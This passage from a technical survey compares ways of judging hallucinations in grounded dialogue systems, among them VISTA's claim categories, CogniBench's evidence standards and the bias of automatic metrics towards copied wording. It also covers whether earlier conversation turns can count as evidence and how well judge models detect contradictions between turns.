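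These results are evidence for VISTA's way of finding unsupported claims, but they don't test its categories. The benchmarks have one label per turn and mostly treat opinions as unsupported, so Lewis and colleagues counted a turn as unsupported if any claim in it was unverified, whether that claim was an opinion or an invented date.

Some of VISTA's lead also came from its prompts, which include worked examples. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, removing the examples lowered VISTA's accuracy on FaithDial from 81.7% to 70.2%. The single-verdict judge had no examples. Its printed prompt also defines a hallucinated answer as one with an unsupported factual claim, so a judge that did not flag an opinion could follow the prompt correctly and still lose accuracy. Even without examples, VISTA stayed well ahead of the single-verdict judge, which scored 55.5% with the same model.

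GPT-5's labels matched the students' on 81.5% of the 888 claims, compared with 47.1% for labelling every claim as verified. It recognised 175 of the 227 subjective claims but only 140 of the 213 that lacked evidence. It marked 41 of those 213 as verified and 20 as subjective.

GPT-5's mistakes largely cancelled out in the total. It put 216 claims in the two categories for unsupported facts and the students put 221 there, but only 159 claims were in both sets. A developer could rely on such a judge to estimate the overall rate of unsupported claims, but not to decide which sentences to remove.

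A weaker judge can get even the overall rate of unsupported factual claims badly wrong. Mistral-7B labelled 105 of the 213 claims that lacked evidence as subjective and another 92 as verified. It found only 26 unsupported factual claims in total, a rate of 2.9%, compared with the students' 24.9%. Under an all-or-nothing rule, an invented claim mislabelled as opinion would still count as a failure.

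Lewis and colleagues tested abstentions separately on 500 replies to single requests, half of them labelled as refusals. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, VISTA found 231 of the 250 refusals and wrongly flagged 28 of the other replies. In 17 of those 28 cases, the reply declined part of the request and answered the rest, so neither label fully fits. Some of the misses came from the first step, in which the judge lists the claims in a reply. When one system refused to hand over strangers' passwords, the judge listed nine claims, mostly about privacy and security, but left out the refusal.

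### CogniBench and inferences from the source

VISTA's "lacking evidence" category combines wild inventions with sensible inferences that go a little beyond the source. *CogniBench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this difference. Its annotators first label a sentence as factual if it restates the source, or cognitive if it goes beyond the source with an inference, explanation or evaluation. Factual statements are then classed as faithful or invented, while cognitive statements are judged by standards borrowed from the law of evidence.

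Courts distinguish direct evidence from circumstantial evidence. A witness who saw rain gives direct evidence that it rained. One who saw people board a train with wet umbrellas gives circumstantial evidence, and the court has to judge whether the inference is sound. CogniBench applies three standards of rising strictness:

- **Rational:** the statement is reasonable to believe, even without support from the source.
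- **Grounded:** the source supports the statement, or the statement follows logically from it.
- **Unequivocal:** no other reasonable interpretation exists, and the wording contains no subjective judgement. This follows the rule that circumstantial evidence can prove guilt only if guilt is the sole reasonable inference.

Annotators apply the standards in order and stop at the first one a statement fails. The highest standard it meets determines its label.

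| Highest standard met | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Misleading | A station has a modern, minimalist design, with a source that covers only its construction and access |
| Rational | Speculative | Life after a long football career is hard for many players, with a source about one player's career and arrest |
| Grounded | Reliable | A highway is an important route, with a source that lists the communities it serves |
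| Unequivocal | Unequivocal | A store's age rule helps keep underage customers away from its alcohol |

Tang and colleagues suggest matching the standard to how the system is used. A fictional character only needs to be rational, a general assistant should be grounded, and a system that gives medical or legal judgements should be unequivocal. One dataset can then serve several kinds of dialogue system, including the companions and characters for which FaithDial's rule is too strict.

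People can still disagree about how to apply the standards. The store in the last example admits people under 21 if they come with an adult over 25, so a critic could question whether the annotators' reading is undeniable. Annotators did agree more often when they answered the questions in order, on 96.19% of statements compared with 91.51% when they chose directly among the labels.

CogniBench contains 2,516 labelled sentences from 179 conversations, which GPT-4 and other models generated from Wikipedia passages. Cognitive statements grew from 15% of the total in the first turns to 50% in the last. Annotators judged 64.8% of cognitive statements to be hallucinations, compared with 13.9% of factual statements. At these rates, the change in mix alone would raise the share of hallucinated sentences from about 22% at the start of a conversation to 39% at the end, an increase that a test using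 only opening turns would miss.

The 64.8% figure depends on the standard, however, because it combines 62.2% speculative statements with 2.6% misleading ones. If a developer required cognitive statements only to be rational, as Tang and colleagues suggest for fictional characters, the rate would be 2.6%, well below the rate for factual statements. The large gap is between statements that restate a source and conclusions that the source must support.

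Tang and colleagues also report that the F1 of existing detectors falls by 31% on cognitive statements, but their detailed results show a clear drop only for two detectors trained on earlier data. A model trained on RAGTruth fell from 45.3 to 11.2, and Fava fell from 12.9 to 5.1. GPT-4 with a simple prompt rose from 46.8 to 66.0.

F1 rises when the class to be detected is more common, so GPT-4's higher score on cognitive statements doesn't mean they are easier to judge. If all sentences were equally long, a detector that flagged every one would score about 79 on cognitive statements and 24 on factual ones. GPT-4 scores well above that level on factual statements but below it on cognitive ones. The detector that Tang and colleagues trained also falls below it on cognitive statements, with 73.8. Only their most elaborate method, which gives GPT-4 contrasting examples and takes a majority vote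 over five answers, did better there than flagging everything, with 81.9.

### Simpler ways to set non-factual content aside

*FineDialFact* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits replies into atomic facts but keeps the three labels of ordinary fact-checking. Its 1,000 facts come from replies by people and language models, and annotators compared each one with Wikipedia passages and the conversation. They labelled 381 "supported", 97 "refuted" and 522 "not enough information". The prompt for judge models assigns opinions and questions to this last group.

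This protects an opinion from being called false and spares the judge a difficult decision. But the largest group, "not enough information", then mixes harmless remarks with inventions that Wikipedia doesn't cover. Lewis and colleagues criticise FineDialFact for this, since a developer who sees that the group is large can't tell which of the two a system produces.

Labelling was still difficult with fewer categories. Cohen's kappa was 0.615 and 0.633 for facts from the two collections of conversations that Chen and colleagues used. One reply gives the capacity of the Stade de France as 80,000, while Wikipedia gives 80,698. The annotators labelled the claim "refuted". Qwen3-32B gave the same label under one prompt but classed the figure as reasonable rounding under another. Removing the category for opinions wouldn't prevent disputes like this, because they arise over plainly factual claims.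 GPT-4o had the best F1 on the harder collection, 0.75, though the version of the paper published in 2026 gives a best score of 0.74.

*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that keeps or drops possible hallucinations according to how harmful they are. The detector is for chatbots that advise consumers in India on legal complaints. A language model lists everything in a reply that might be a hallucination. A second prompt then scores each item's severity from 1 to 5, and the detector drops anything below 4.

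In their example, a user asks about consumer courts in the state of Tripura. The chatbot names a commission in Agartala, gives two phone numbers and offers further help, none of which appears in the retrieved documents. The commission gets a severity of 4 and the phone numbers get 5, because errors could lead the user to look for a body that doesn't exist or call the wrong number. The offer of help gets 1, so the detector ignores it.

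The filter reduces false alarms. Two existing detectors found over 96% of the hallucinations in 115 conversations, but their precision was only 31% and 28%, partly because they flagged suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks. With GPT-4o mini, HalluDetect had 54% precision and 94% recall. The annotators had used HalluDetect to help find hallucinations in these conversations, which may have biased the comparison in its favour.

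In some cases, scoring a claim's severity is a poor substitute for identifying its kind. A small factual error could score 3 and be filtered out along with the polite offers, so the final list can't show how often a system invents minor details. This may be a sensible tradeoff for a legal chatbot. The detector also missed some serious errors, including a false street address for an airline's office.

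### Which claims are worth checking

Many factual claims are too obvious to need checking. Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025), in *WILDCLAIMS*, give "Cows drink water" as an example. They studied 3,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, leaving out mathematics and programming. The conversations show how often factual claims occur in ordinary use, though they are not grounded dialogues, since the system had no source to follow.

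The team ran two existing extraction methods on the same 7,587 replies. The first produced 31,108 claims (4.1 per reply) and the second 90,797 (12.0 per reply). People judged 100 claims from each method and considered 40% of the first method's claims and 64% of the second's worth checking. The two main annotators agreed moderately well, with kappas of 0.672 and 0.580.

From these samples, Joko and colleagues estimate that at least 18% of conversations contain a claim worth checking under one extraction method, and at least 51% under another. The estimates are deliberately low because they assume that no conversation contains more than one claim. When GPT-4.1 judged every claim instead, the figure was 76%.

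Many of these claims appeared in replies to users who hadn't asked for information. Only about a third of the users' messages were requests for information. One user wanted a fake lawsuit, and the system based it on a law that doesn't exist. Another asked for a story about English knights in 14th-century Japan, and the reply included claims about samurai customs of the time. A developer therefore can't tell from the user's request alone which replies need checking.

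The gap between the two extraction methods is a problem for every rate based on claims. If a reply contains one invention, the rate is about 25% when the extractor lists four claims and 8% when it lists twelve, so two systems' rates are comparable only if the same extractor processed the replies of both. Poor splitting can also produce items that aren't claims. In FineDialFact, one reply that listed regional television channels became 13 "facts", several of which were only channel names.

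### The case for a simpler rule

Supporters of an all-or-nothing rule can point out that annotators have fewer decisions to make. One of VISTA's prompts includes the claim that most people prefer front-loading washing machines because they look more modern, and labels it subjective because it concerns preferences. But a survey could test what most people prefer, so "lacking evidence" seems at least as good a label. Under AIS, annotators don't have to choose between these labels, and the claim fails because the source contains nothing about people's preferences.

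Studies differ on how much annotators disagree when they sort claims by kind. Annotators for DialFact had trouble separating verifiable replies from the rest, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.49. The students who labelled VISTA's claims reached 0.832 with five categories, which suggests that training and clear definitions help. But their task was easier in one respect, because they started with a list of claims that a model had drafted. The 0.832 also covers only claims that matched between annotators, so it leaves out disagreements about what the reply had claimed.

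VISTA partly answers the objection because it decides whether a claim is verified before it considers why not. A developer can therefore ignore the categories and count every unverified claim, so a dispute about washing machines changes the explanation of a failure but not the number of failures. That no longer holds if the developer reports only unsupported facts, as Mistral-7B's rate of 2.9% shows.

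Judging each claim by its kind also takes more computation than giving a single verdict. A single-verdict judge needs one model call per turn. VISTA needs one call to list the claims, one to check each claim and one to sort each unverified claim, or about seven for the average turn in the students' sample. Lewis and colleagues report that a FaithDial conversation takes between 10 seconds and 3 minutes to check. HalluDetect uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as the chatbot it checks. The extra time and computation are acceptable for testing a system before release, but they could be a burden if every reply had to pass the check before a user saw it.

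False statements about the speaker are harder to judge under this view. If a chatbot claims to be an engineer, VISTA classes the claim as subjective because it concerns personal experience, then adds it to the store of accepted claims. FaithDial would count the same claim as a hallucination, since a chatbot has no profession. In VISTA, a developer can add facts about the system to the store before the conversation starts, such as that it is a virtual museum guide, and a judge could then recognise the conflict. Lewis and colleagues started their tests with an empty store, so they did not test whether this works.

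## Whether metrics detect support or shared wording

To judge either whole replies or single claims, researchers need a metric that detects whether a source supports a statement. Supported statements tend to repeat the source's words, so a metric that measures only shared wording will match human labels fairly often. But it will also accept false statements that reuse the source's words and reject accurate paraphrases.

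### Eight metrics on BEGIN

Dziri and colleagues tested eight metrics on the later, three-label version of BEGIN. BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and F1 count the words or phrases that a reply shares with its source. BERTScore, BARTScore and BLEURT use language models to estimate how similar the two texts are in meaning. The other two metrics are Q² and an entailment classifier.

Supported replies had the highest median scores on the word-overlap and similarity metrics, but many unsupported replies also scored well. Generic replies had lower medians than unsupported ones, probably because a reply like "Hello there!" shares almost no words with an encyclopedia passage. Q² scored generic and unsupported replies about the same. Filtering out the lowest-scoring replies would therefore remove harmless generic replies along with unsupported ones, or even before them.

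The classifier predicts one of the three labels directly. The team trained two language models, T5 and RoBERTa, on several kinds of data. The table gives their macro-average F1 on BEGIN's test replies.

| Training data | T5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, a general set of sentence pairs | 34.6% | 36.4% |
| Dialogue NLI | 25.6% | 27.2% |
| AugWow, synthetic replies for fact-checking | 37.8% | 29.7% |
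| BEGIN-Adversarial | 45.9% | 41.1% |
| MNLI, then BEGIN-Adversarial | 45.3% | 45.2% |

No version of the classifier scored above 46%, while individual annotators' labels matched the majority vote with 96.4% precision. The comparison favours the annotators, since each one's vote presumably counted towards the majority. But the classifiers were still weak. The two versions trained on Dialogue NLI had roughly the same macro F1 as a program that labelled every reply "not attributable", which would get about 27%.

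Part of the failure may come from the team treating the entailment models' "neither" label as "generic". "Neither" is also the correct label for an invented fact that the source doesn't mention, so an entailment model could judge a reply correctly and still get the wrong BEGIN label. This may help explain why a much larger entailment model did far better on BEGIN in AttributionBench, which uses yes-or-no labels.

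The most useful training data was BEGIN-Adversarial, a set of about 8,000 examples that the team made from Wizard of Wikipedia. Its supported examples are human replies that contain no first-person pronouns and share at least a quarter of their words with the source. Its generic examples are GPT-2 replies generated with reduced randomness.

To produce the unsupported examples, the team altered a source by swapping its subject and object, or by replacing verbs or names, and had GPT-2 write a reply from the altered version. They also negated human replies, replaced adjectives with their opposites, and borrowed replies from other conversations on the same topic. Classifiers trained on BEGIN-Adversarial outperformed those trained on much larger datasets. However, the dataset's rule for supported examples excludes the loosest paraphrases, so it contains few supported replies that share little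 wording with the source.

### Copied errors and supported paraphrases

To find out whether the metrics recognised support or only copying, Dziri and colleagues split the replies into three groups by density, which measures how much of a reply consists of long copied passages. If a reply has n words and the fragments it copies from the source have lengths f₁, f₂ and so on, the usual formula is

density = (f₁² + f₂² + …) / n.

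Squaring the lengths makes one long fragment count for more than several short ones. Coverage, a simpler measure, is the share of the reply's words that also appear in the source.

The New York passage from BEGIN can illustrate the problem. In 37 words, it names the five boroughs, including Manhattan, and explains that they "were consolidated into a single city in 1898". Here are two invented replies:

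| Reply | Supported? | Coverage | Density | F1 with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five boroughs were consolidated into a single city in 1798. | No | 91% | 5.3 | 0.42 |
| Manhattan joined up with four other areas just before 1900. | Yes | 10% | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The false reply gets only the century wrong. It copies fragments of three and seven words from the passage, so its density is (9 + 49) / 11, or 5.3. The accurate reply shares only the word "Manhattan" with the passage, so its F1 is about a tenth of the false reply's.

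The same reversal appeared in BEGIN's real replies. Every metric, including those designed to compare meaning, gave higher average scores to unsupported replies that copied heavily than to supported replies that paraphrased. Similarly, the classifiers recognised supported replies much more reliably when the wording was copied, and they were usually worse at catching unsupported replies that copied.

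Systems produce such errors by joining pieces of the source that don't belong together. In one conversation, a system claimed that Ringo Starr created Pokémon and George Carlin directed it. The source mentions both men, but as narrators of *Thomas the Tank Engine*.

Q² did better than the other metrics on paraphrases. Among the replies with the lowest density, it was the only metric that still clearly separated supported from unsupported ones. This may be because it compares short answers, so the wording around them matters less.

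Copying still raised Q²'s scores, and the New York replies illustrate a possible reason. For the false reply, Q² might generate questions about what was consolidated and when. The answer "the five boroughs" matches the source but "1798" doesn't, so the reply would score 0.5. For the accurate reply, Q² might generate a question about what Manhattan joined up with, find no answer in the passage, and give a score of 0. A metric can therefore rank paraphrases well against each other and still score an accurate paraphrase below a false reply that copies the source's wording.

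For a dataset of answers about finance, *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) measured the share of each answer's phrases that also appeared in the source. This measure separated supported from hallucinated answers better than length did, but the supported answers fell into two clusters, one of near-copies and one of loose paraphrases. A quarter of the supported answers scored 0.150 or less, while three quarters of the hallucinated ones scored at least 0.241. A cut-off of 0.2 would therefore reject at least a quarter of the supported answers and accept at least three quarters of the hallucinated ones.

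### Whether longer sources cause the errors

The metrics in the BEGIN study performed especially poorly on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, which have much longer sources than Wizard of Wikipedia. They gave supported and unsupported replies from these two datasets nearly the same scores. The classifiers also did worse on these datasets. For example, the F1 of RoBERTa trained on MNLI was 10 points lower for supported replies from TopicalChat than for those from Wizard of Wikipedia.

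A longer source can greatly lower a reply's word-overlap F1. Suppose a 15-word reply copies all its words from the source. If the source has 27 words, the average for Wizard of Wikipedia, the reply's F1 is 2 × 15 / (15 + 27), or 0.71. If the source has 271 words, the average for TopicalChat, the F1 is 0.10, although the reply is just as well supported. A longer source also contains more words that an unsupported reply could match by chance.

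Length may matter less for the other metrics, because the datasets also differ in subject and style. BEGIN-Adversarial comes entirely from Wizard of Wikipedia, so for classifiers trained on it, the Wizard of Wikipedia part of the test was closer to their training data than the other parts were.

An experiment can separate the two explanations by adding irrelevant text to the same evidence. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, using three sets of claims and five openly available language models. They placed the evidence at 11 positions in a Wikipedia passage about llamas, with total lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens.

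Accuracy generally fell as the text grew longer, and it was lower when the evidence was in the middle than at the beginning or end. On one set of claims, Qwen2.5-7B was 82% accurate when given the evidence alone. When the evidence was in the middle of the filler text, its accuracy fell to 63% at 2,048 tokens and 52% at 16,384. The larger and newer Qwen3-32B was much steadier, scoring 82% with the evidence alone and between 76% and 83% with the evidence in the middle.

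Length can therefore reduce accuracy even when the claims and evidence stay the same. But the shortest text in this experiment was several times as long as a typical TopicalChat source, and the models were much larger than BEGIN's classifiers, so it's unclear from these results how much of the decline on BEGIN came from length. A more direct test would be to add irrelevant text to the Wizard of Wikipedia sources and score the same replies again.

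### The same weakness in tests for summaries

Metrics for summaries also give higher scores to copied text. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared metrics' scores with human labels and with simple features of the text, such as density. It used SummEval's ratings of 16 systems for summaries and labelled replies from the first version of BEGIN for dialogue.

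| Metric | Text judged | Correlation with people | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | Summaries | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE, an entailment metric | Summaries | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| MNLI+Adv, an entailment metric | Replies | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| USL-H, a general metric of reply quality | Replies | 0.30 | 0.52 |

Some correlation with density is reasonable, because people also judge copied text to be supported more often. But for summaries, density correlated with the human labels at roughly 0.38, about the same as DAE did. A metric that matched the human labels perfectly would therefore correlate with density at about 0.38, half of DAE's 0.76. For replies, density and coverage each agreed with people better than either of the two metrics did.

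Other dialogue metrics rate the general quality of a reply, but their scores correlated with the reply's length and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. On TopicalChat, USL-H had a correlation of 0.32 with human ratings and 0.36 with length. A simple combination of length and perplexity matched human ratings better than any of the three quality metrics tested there, although neither feature takes the conversation into account.

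The bias can also affect which system a developer chooses. Durmus and colleagues measured how often metrics picked the more faithful of two summarization systems. Across all pairs, density was right 81.0% of the time, DAE 80.4% and FactCC 78.9%. Among systems that were highly faithful but copied relatively little, the figures fell to 40.5%, 37.9% and 38.3%, which is worse than choosing at random.

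To reduce the bias, they trained a new metric on FactCC's data. One part of the model learned to judge faithfulness while another learned to predict density from the same internal representation. The training penalised representations that made density easy to predict. The new metric ranked 85.3% of all pairs correctly and 59.2% of pairs in the difficult group. This is a clear improvement, but 59.2% is not far above guessing, and they tested the method only on summaries.

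Summaries and replies therefore share this weakness, but it may matter more in dialogue, because Wizard of Wikipedia and FaithDial both discouraged copying. A metric that favours copying will tend to undervalue the replies these datasets were meant to collect.

### Summaries of conversations

Metrics can also fail when the source is a conversation. Research on this problem is often labeled "dialogue", but the metrics judge a summary against the conversation rather than judging a reply.

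*ED-FAITH* (Huang, Celikyilmaz and Li, 2022) tested metrics on summaries of SAMSum, a set of about 16,000 everyday chat conversations. It used existing human ratings, from 1 to 10, of summaries from six systems. CTC, a metric trained on news, had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.43 on CNN/DailyMail but only 0.11 on SAMSum. BARTScore, which estimates how likely a language model is to produce the summary from the source, initially had a correlation of 0.18 on SAMSum. Training it on SAMSum and teaching it to give low probabilities to corrupted summaries raised the correlation to 0.34.

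The type of summary may matter as much as whether the source is news or conversation. T0-Score, the best metric in Huang and colleagues' study, reached 0.46 on CNN/DailyMail but only 0.19 on XSum, though both are news datasets. Its score on SAMSum, a dialogue dataset, fell between the two at 0.38.

In *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected labels for 750 summaries of 150 SAMSum conversations. They found errors in 17% of the human-written summaries and in 36% to 50% of the machine-written ones, depending on the system. The most common problem was confusion about who did what to whom. In one chat, a child asks if "Nanna" is coming to visit, and Winnie, who is Nanna, replies that Nanna has broken her leg. One system wrote that "Winnie's Nanna" had broken her leg, which takes all its words from the conversation but invents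 another person.

The released version of FactCC could not make usable predictions on these conversations. Wang and colleagues proposed a different test, FacEval, which measures how often a summarization system assigns a higher probability to a correct summary than to a corrupted one. They trained 164 systems of deliberately varied quality and checked whether each metric ranked them in the expected order. FacEval's average rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.77 for an entailment model and 0.35 for FEQA.

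This comparison favours FacEval, because about half the systems were trained on data corrupted with the same kinds of edits that FacEval uses. ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, also reached 0.94, so a metric could rank these systems well without being a good test of support. FacEval can't judge individual summaries, and it needs access to the system's probabilities.

*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) uses longer conversations, drawn from 50 broadcast interviews and 50 city council meetings of 800 to 1,200 words each. Five language models summarised three topics from each conversation, and professional linguists labelled every sentence in the 1,479 summaries. The table shows the balanced accuracy of four metrics on single sentences, separately for a conversation's main topics and for topics it barely covers.

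| Metric | Interviews, main | Interviews, marginal | Meetings, main | Meetings, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, untrained version | 66.1% | 73.9% | 63.9% | 80.6% |
| AlignScore | 69.2% | 76.2% | 61.2% | 78.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.6% | 68.9% | 56.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4 | 64.9% | 80.2% | 67.5% | 90.3% |

All four metrics did worse on the main topics. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because summaries of marginal topics contain more material from outside the conversation, which metrics detect relatively well. Errors about the main topics more often rearrange what speakers said. For example, one summary described a current fleet as over budget when the speaker meant its planned replacement. Errors that reused the source's wording were also harder to catch on BEGIN.

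These studies give developers good reason to retest a metric before using it on an unfamiliar kind of text. They don't measure how well metrics handle replies, because the summaries contain no greetings or questions to a user. Much of the difficulty comes from slang, pronouns and changes of speaker in the source, which a Wikipedia passage doesn't have. The results are most relevant to grounded dialogue when a checker must use the earlier conversation as evidence.

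### Whether newer judge models have the same bias

Large language models can recognise paraphrases that older metrics miss, but studies still find them biased towards copied wording. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three smaller models built for fact-checking on 11 datasets, mostly of summaries and answers to questions. They sorted the claims by the share of their word pairs that also appeared in the source.

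For summaries and long answers, the models caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared much of their wording with the source. They also tended to reject supported claims that were heavily paraphrased. GPT-4 Turbo and the best specialised model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had similar average balanced accuracies, at 76.2% and 77.4%, but differed in which claims they flagged. On five of the 14 sets into which Godbole and Jia split the material, the two models agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged.

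In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) trained a simple classifier on surface features such as word overlap, then tested metrics on the summaries it confidently misjudged. Every metric did worse on these summaries, although GPT-4o mini and some of the specialised models declined less than the older metrics. Some of the decline may come from mistakes in the human labels, since a mislabelled summary would also look like one the classifier had misjudged.

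They also found that empty phrases could raise scores. AlignScore's score for a claim about the release date of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76 after they added a sentence asserting that the summary contained what the document discussed. GPT-4o mini was much less sensitive to such additions.

When scoring summaries, GPT-4o mini sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia-style documents altered to contain false information. It scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered documents, it scored an unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases. In grounded dialogue, a model that judges responses this way could accept hallucinations that happen to be true.

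*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found a similar preference for literal wording in judge models used in qualitative research. The models gave low faithfulness scores to some interpretations that human raters considered accurate, because the interpretations went beyond a speaker's literal words. They gave top scores to others that repeated the speaker's topic but explained little. These examples come from the cases where the models and people disagreed most, so they don't show how common the problem is.

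A detector can avoid this bias. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) studied AI agents that fill in details, such as dates, when they use software on a person's behalf. Of the correct details, 73.2% appeared word for word in the conversation, but so did 51.1% of the hallucinated ones. Word matching had a ROC AUC of 67.0%, while the paper's detector reached 96.6%. However, checking one detail in a software request is a narrower task than judging a conversational reply.

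None of these studies tested grounded dialogue replies, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. GPT-5 did well on BEGIN with VISTA's procedure, but overall accuracy can't rule out a preference for copying. A judge could do well on the easy replies and still fail on copied errors and loose paraphrases. To detect such a preference, researchers would need to report accuracy separately for each level of copying, as Dziri and colleagues did.

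Long sources create a further problem for checkers that split a document into chunks. Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and then on chunks of about 500 tokens, and looked at claims whose wording came from more than one chunk. On eight of 11 datasets, splitting the document changed over 10% of the verdicts on these claims from supported to unsupported. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. Checkers that use chunks are therefore particularly prone to rejecting replies that combine facts from distant parts of a source.

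Paraphrasing can also lower scores on long sources. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o rewrite summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers without changing their meaning. AlignScore gave much lower scores to paraphrased summaries of court judgments. MiniCheck's scores changed little overall, but it had trouble when a rewrite expressed the same fact with a negation. No human checked the rewritten summaries, so some of the lower scores may reflect real errors that GPT-4o introduced.

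Few benchmarks would reveal such failures, because their sources are too short. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) points out that the longest source in RAGTruth has only 2,632 tokens. Its own test uses documents of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, and a language model inserted errors into half of the responses.

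## Whether earlier turns count as evidence

Whether a reply is supported can depend on earlier turns in the conversation as well as on the source. The reply may make sense only because of an earlier turn, repeat a fact established there, or contradict something the system has already told the user. A test that compares one text with one source doesn't detect any of these cases.

Lewis and colleagues give an example from FaithDial of a reply that can't be understood without an earlier turn. One speaker has introduced the Chainsmokers, an American DJ duo, and the other asks to hear more. The first speaker replies that "the EDM-pop duo" had a breakthrough in 2014 with the song #Selfie. The source supports this, but someone reading the reply alone can't tell who the duo is. That is probably why its original label was "unsupported".

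In another FaithDial conversation, a speaker mentions that everyone called Elvis Presley the king of rock and roll. Later, the same speaker compares that title with Michael Jackson's title, the king of pop. The source for the later turn is a passage about Jackson that confirms his title, but only the earlier turn supports the claim about Presley.

A system can contradict itself about things that no source covers. Suppose one of its replies is "My brother lives out of town" and a later one is "My brother lives in the city." An encyclopedia passage supports neither reply, so comparing each one with the source can't reveal that they conflict.

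The definitions behind the older benchmarks cover only the Chainsmokers case. Under AIS, annotators use the earlier turns to work out what a reply means, then compare that meaning with the source passage. FaithDial's definition requires the supporting facts to come from Kₙ, the source for the current turn. The claim about Presley would fail under both.

The argument for counting earlier turns as evidence is that people don't prove a fact again each time they mention it. Linguists call the propositions that speakers treat as shared knowledge "common ground", and later turns build on it. The argument against is that some earlier statements are wrong. If they all counted as evidence, a system could make an invention "supported" by repeating it. It also matters who made the statement. A user is a good authority on the date of their own flight, but not on the population of New York.

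### VISTA's store of accepted claims

VISTA takes a middle course by counting an earlier claim as evidence only if the judge model accepted it at the time. If Aₙ₋₁ is the store of claims accepted before turn n, a claim in the new reply can rest on any part of

Kₙ ∪ Aₙ₋₁

instead of Kₙ alone, where ∪ means that the two sets are combined. Lewis and colleagues describe this as stricter than common ground, because VISTA tracks what is verifiably true and not merely what the speakers believe.

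This safeguard depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge mislabels an invented claim as verified or subjective, as Mistral-7B did with most of the claims that lacked evidence in the students' sample, the claim enters the store. It could then count as evidence when the system repeats it.

VISTA extracts claims only from the system's turns, so the store has no record of what the user said, such as the date of a flight. But some worked examples in VISTA's prompts list facts about the user, such as a home state, as background knowledge, so a developer could supply such facts that way.

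To find out which parts of VISTA matter, Lewis and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured accuracy on 2,229 FaithDial replies, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Version of VISTA | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 81.70% |
| No history when extracting claims | 77.24% |
| No stored claims when verifying | 81.74% |

On FaithDial, VISTA made about 100 more mistakes without the history, while removing the store changed its total by about one reply. Earlier turns in this test therefore helped the judge work out what a reply meant, as in the Chainsmokers example, but were almost useless as evidence.

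### Why older benchmarks barely register the effect

The labels partly explain this result. Lewis and colleagues point out that annotators for these benchmarks were told to check claims only against the retrieved document. A reply based on an earlier turn may therefore be labeled "unsupported", and a method that correctly finds the support loses a point.

Such cases are also rare. When the students relabelled 227 turns from the four benchmarks, they changed only eight from unsupported to supported. Six of these changes (2.6% of the 227 turns) depended on the conversation, and the other two involved garbled text. Most FaithDial replies need no evidence beyond their own source passage, because Wizard of Wikipedia supplied new passages at each turn.

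BEGIN and AIS also label only the last turn of each conversation, so researchers can't use those labels to follow a claim from one reply to the next. Lewis and colleagues expect replies to depend on earlier turns more often as systems hold longer conversations, but testing this would require new labels that allow those turns as evidence.

### Contradictions between turns

The older benchmarks contain too few contradictions to test, so Lewis and colleagues used 500 conversations from the RGM-Contradictions dataset. In half of them, a machine-written turn contradicts something the same speaker said earlier. The conversations have no source, so the test measures consistency between turns rather than support from a source.

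In its normal form, VISTA uses the history to extract claims but not to verify or sort them. At those later steps, the judge receives only separate statements, such as the two about where the assistant's brother lives. These don't strictly conflict, because the assistant might have two brothers, but someone reading the conversation would know that both are about the same person.

Lewis and colleagues therefore tried a version of VISTA that gives the judge the full history at every step. The table shows the F1 for detecting contradictions. The last column is for a judge that reads the conversation and gives a single verdict.

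| Judge model | Normal VISTA | With full history | With full history, no store | Single verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen-32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Llama-8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 67.0 |

The history helped every model, and GPT-5 most of all. With it, GPT-5 caught 216 of the 250 contradictions, up from 38, while its false alarms rose only from 17 to 36. Without the history, GPT-4o did much better than GPT-5, perhaps because it more readily treated two similar claims as being about the same person.

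GPT-5 did slightly better still when it read the conversation and gave a single verdict. It lost only one point when it had the history but no store, whereas DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-8B each lost more than 20. A list of earlier claims seems to help models that struggle to find the relevant statement in a conversation, but the strongest models of late 2026 may gain little from it.

Llama-8B's score of 67.0 for single verdicts is misleading. It flagged 455 of the 500 conversations, and a program that flagged all 500 would score 66.7.

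Even GPT-5's flags would be less reliable in ordinary use, where contradictions are much less common. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations contain one. At the rates in this test, GPT-5 with full history would catch about 17 of them but also flag about 141 consistent conversations, so only 11% of its flags would be right. With single verdicts, the figure would be 18%. A developer could use either method to select conversations for people to read, but not to count contradictions automatically.

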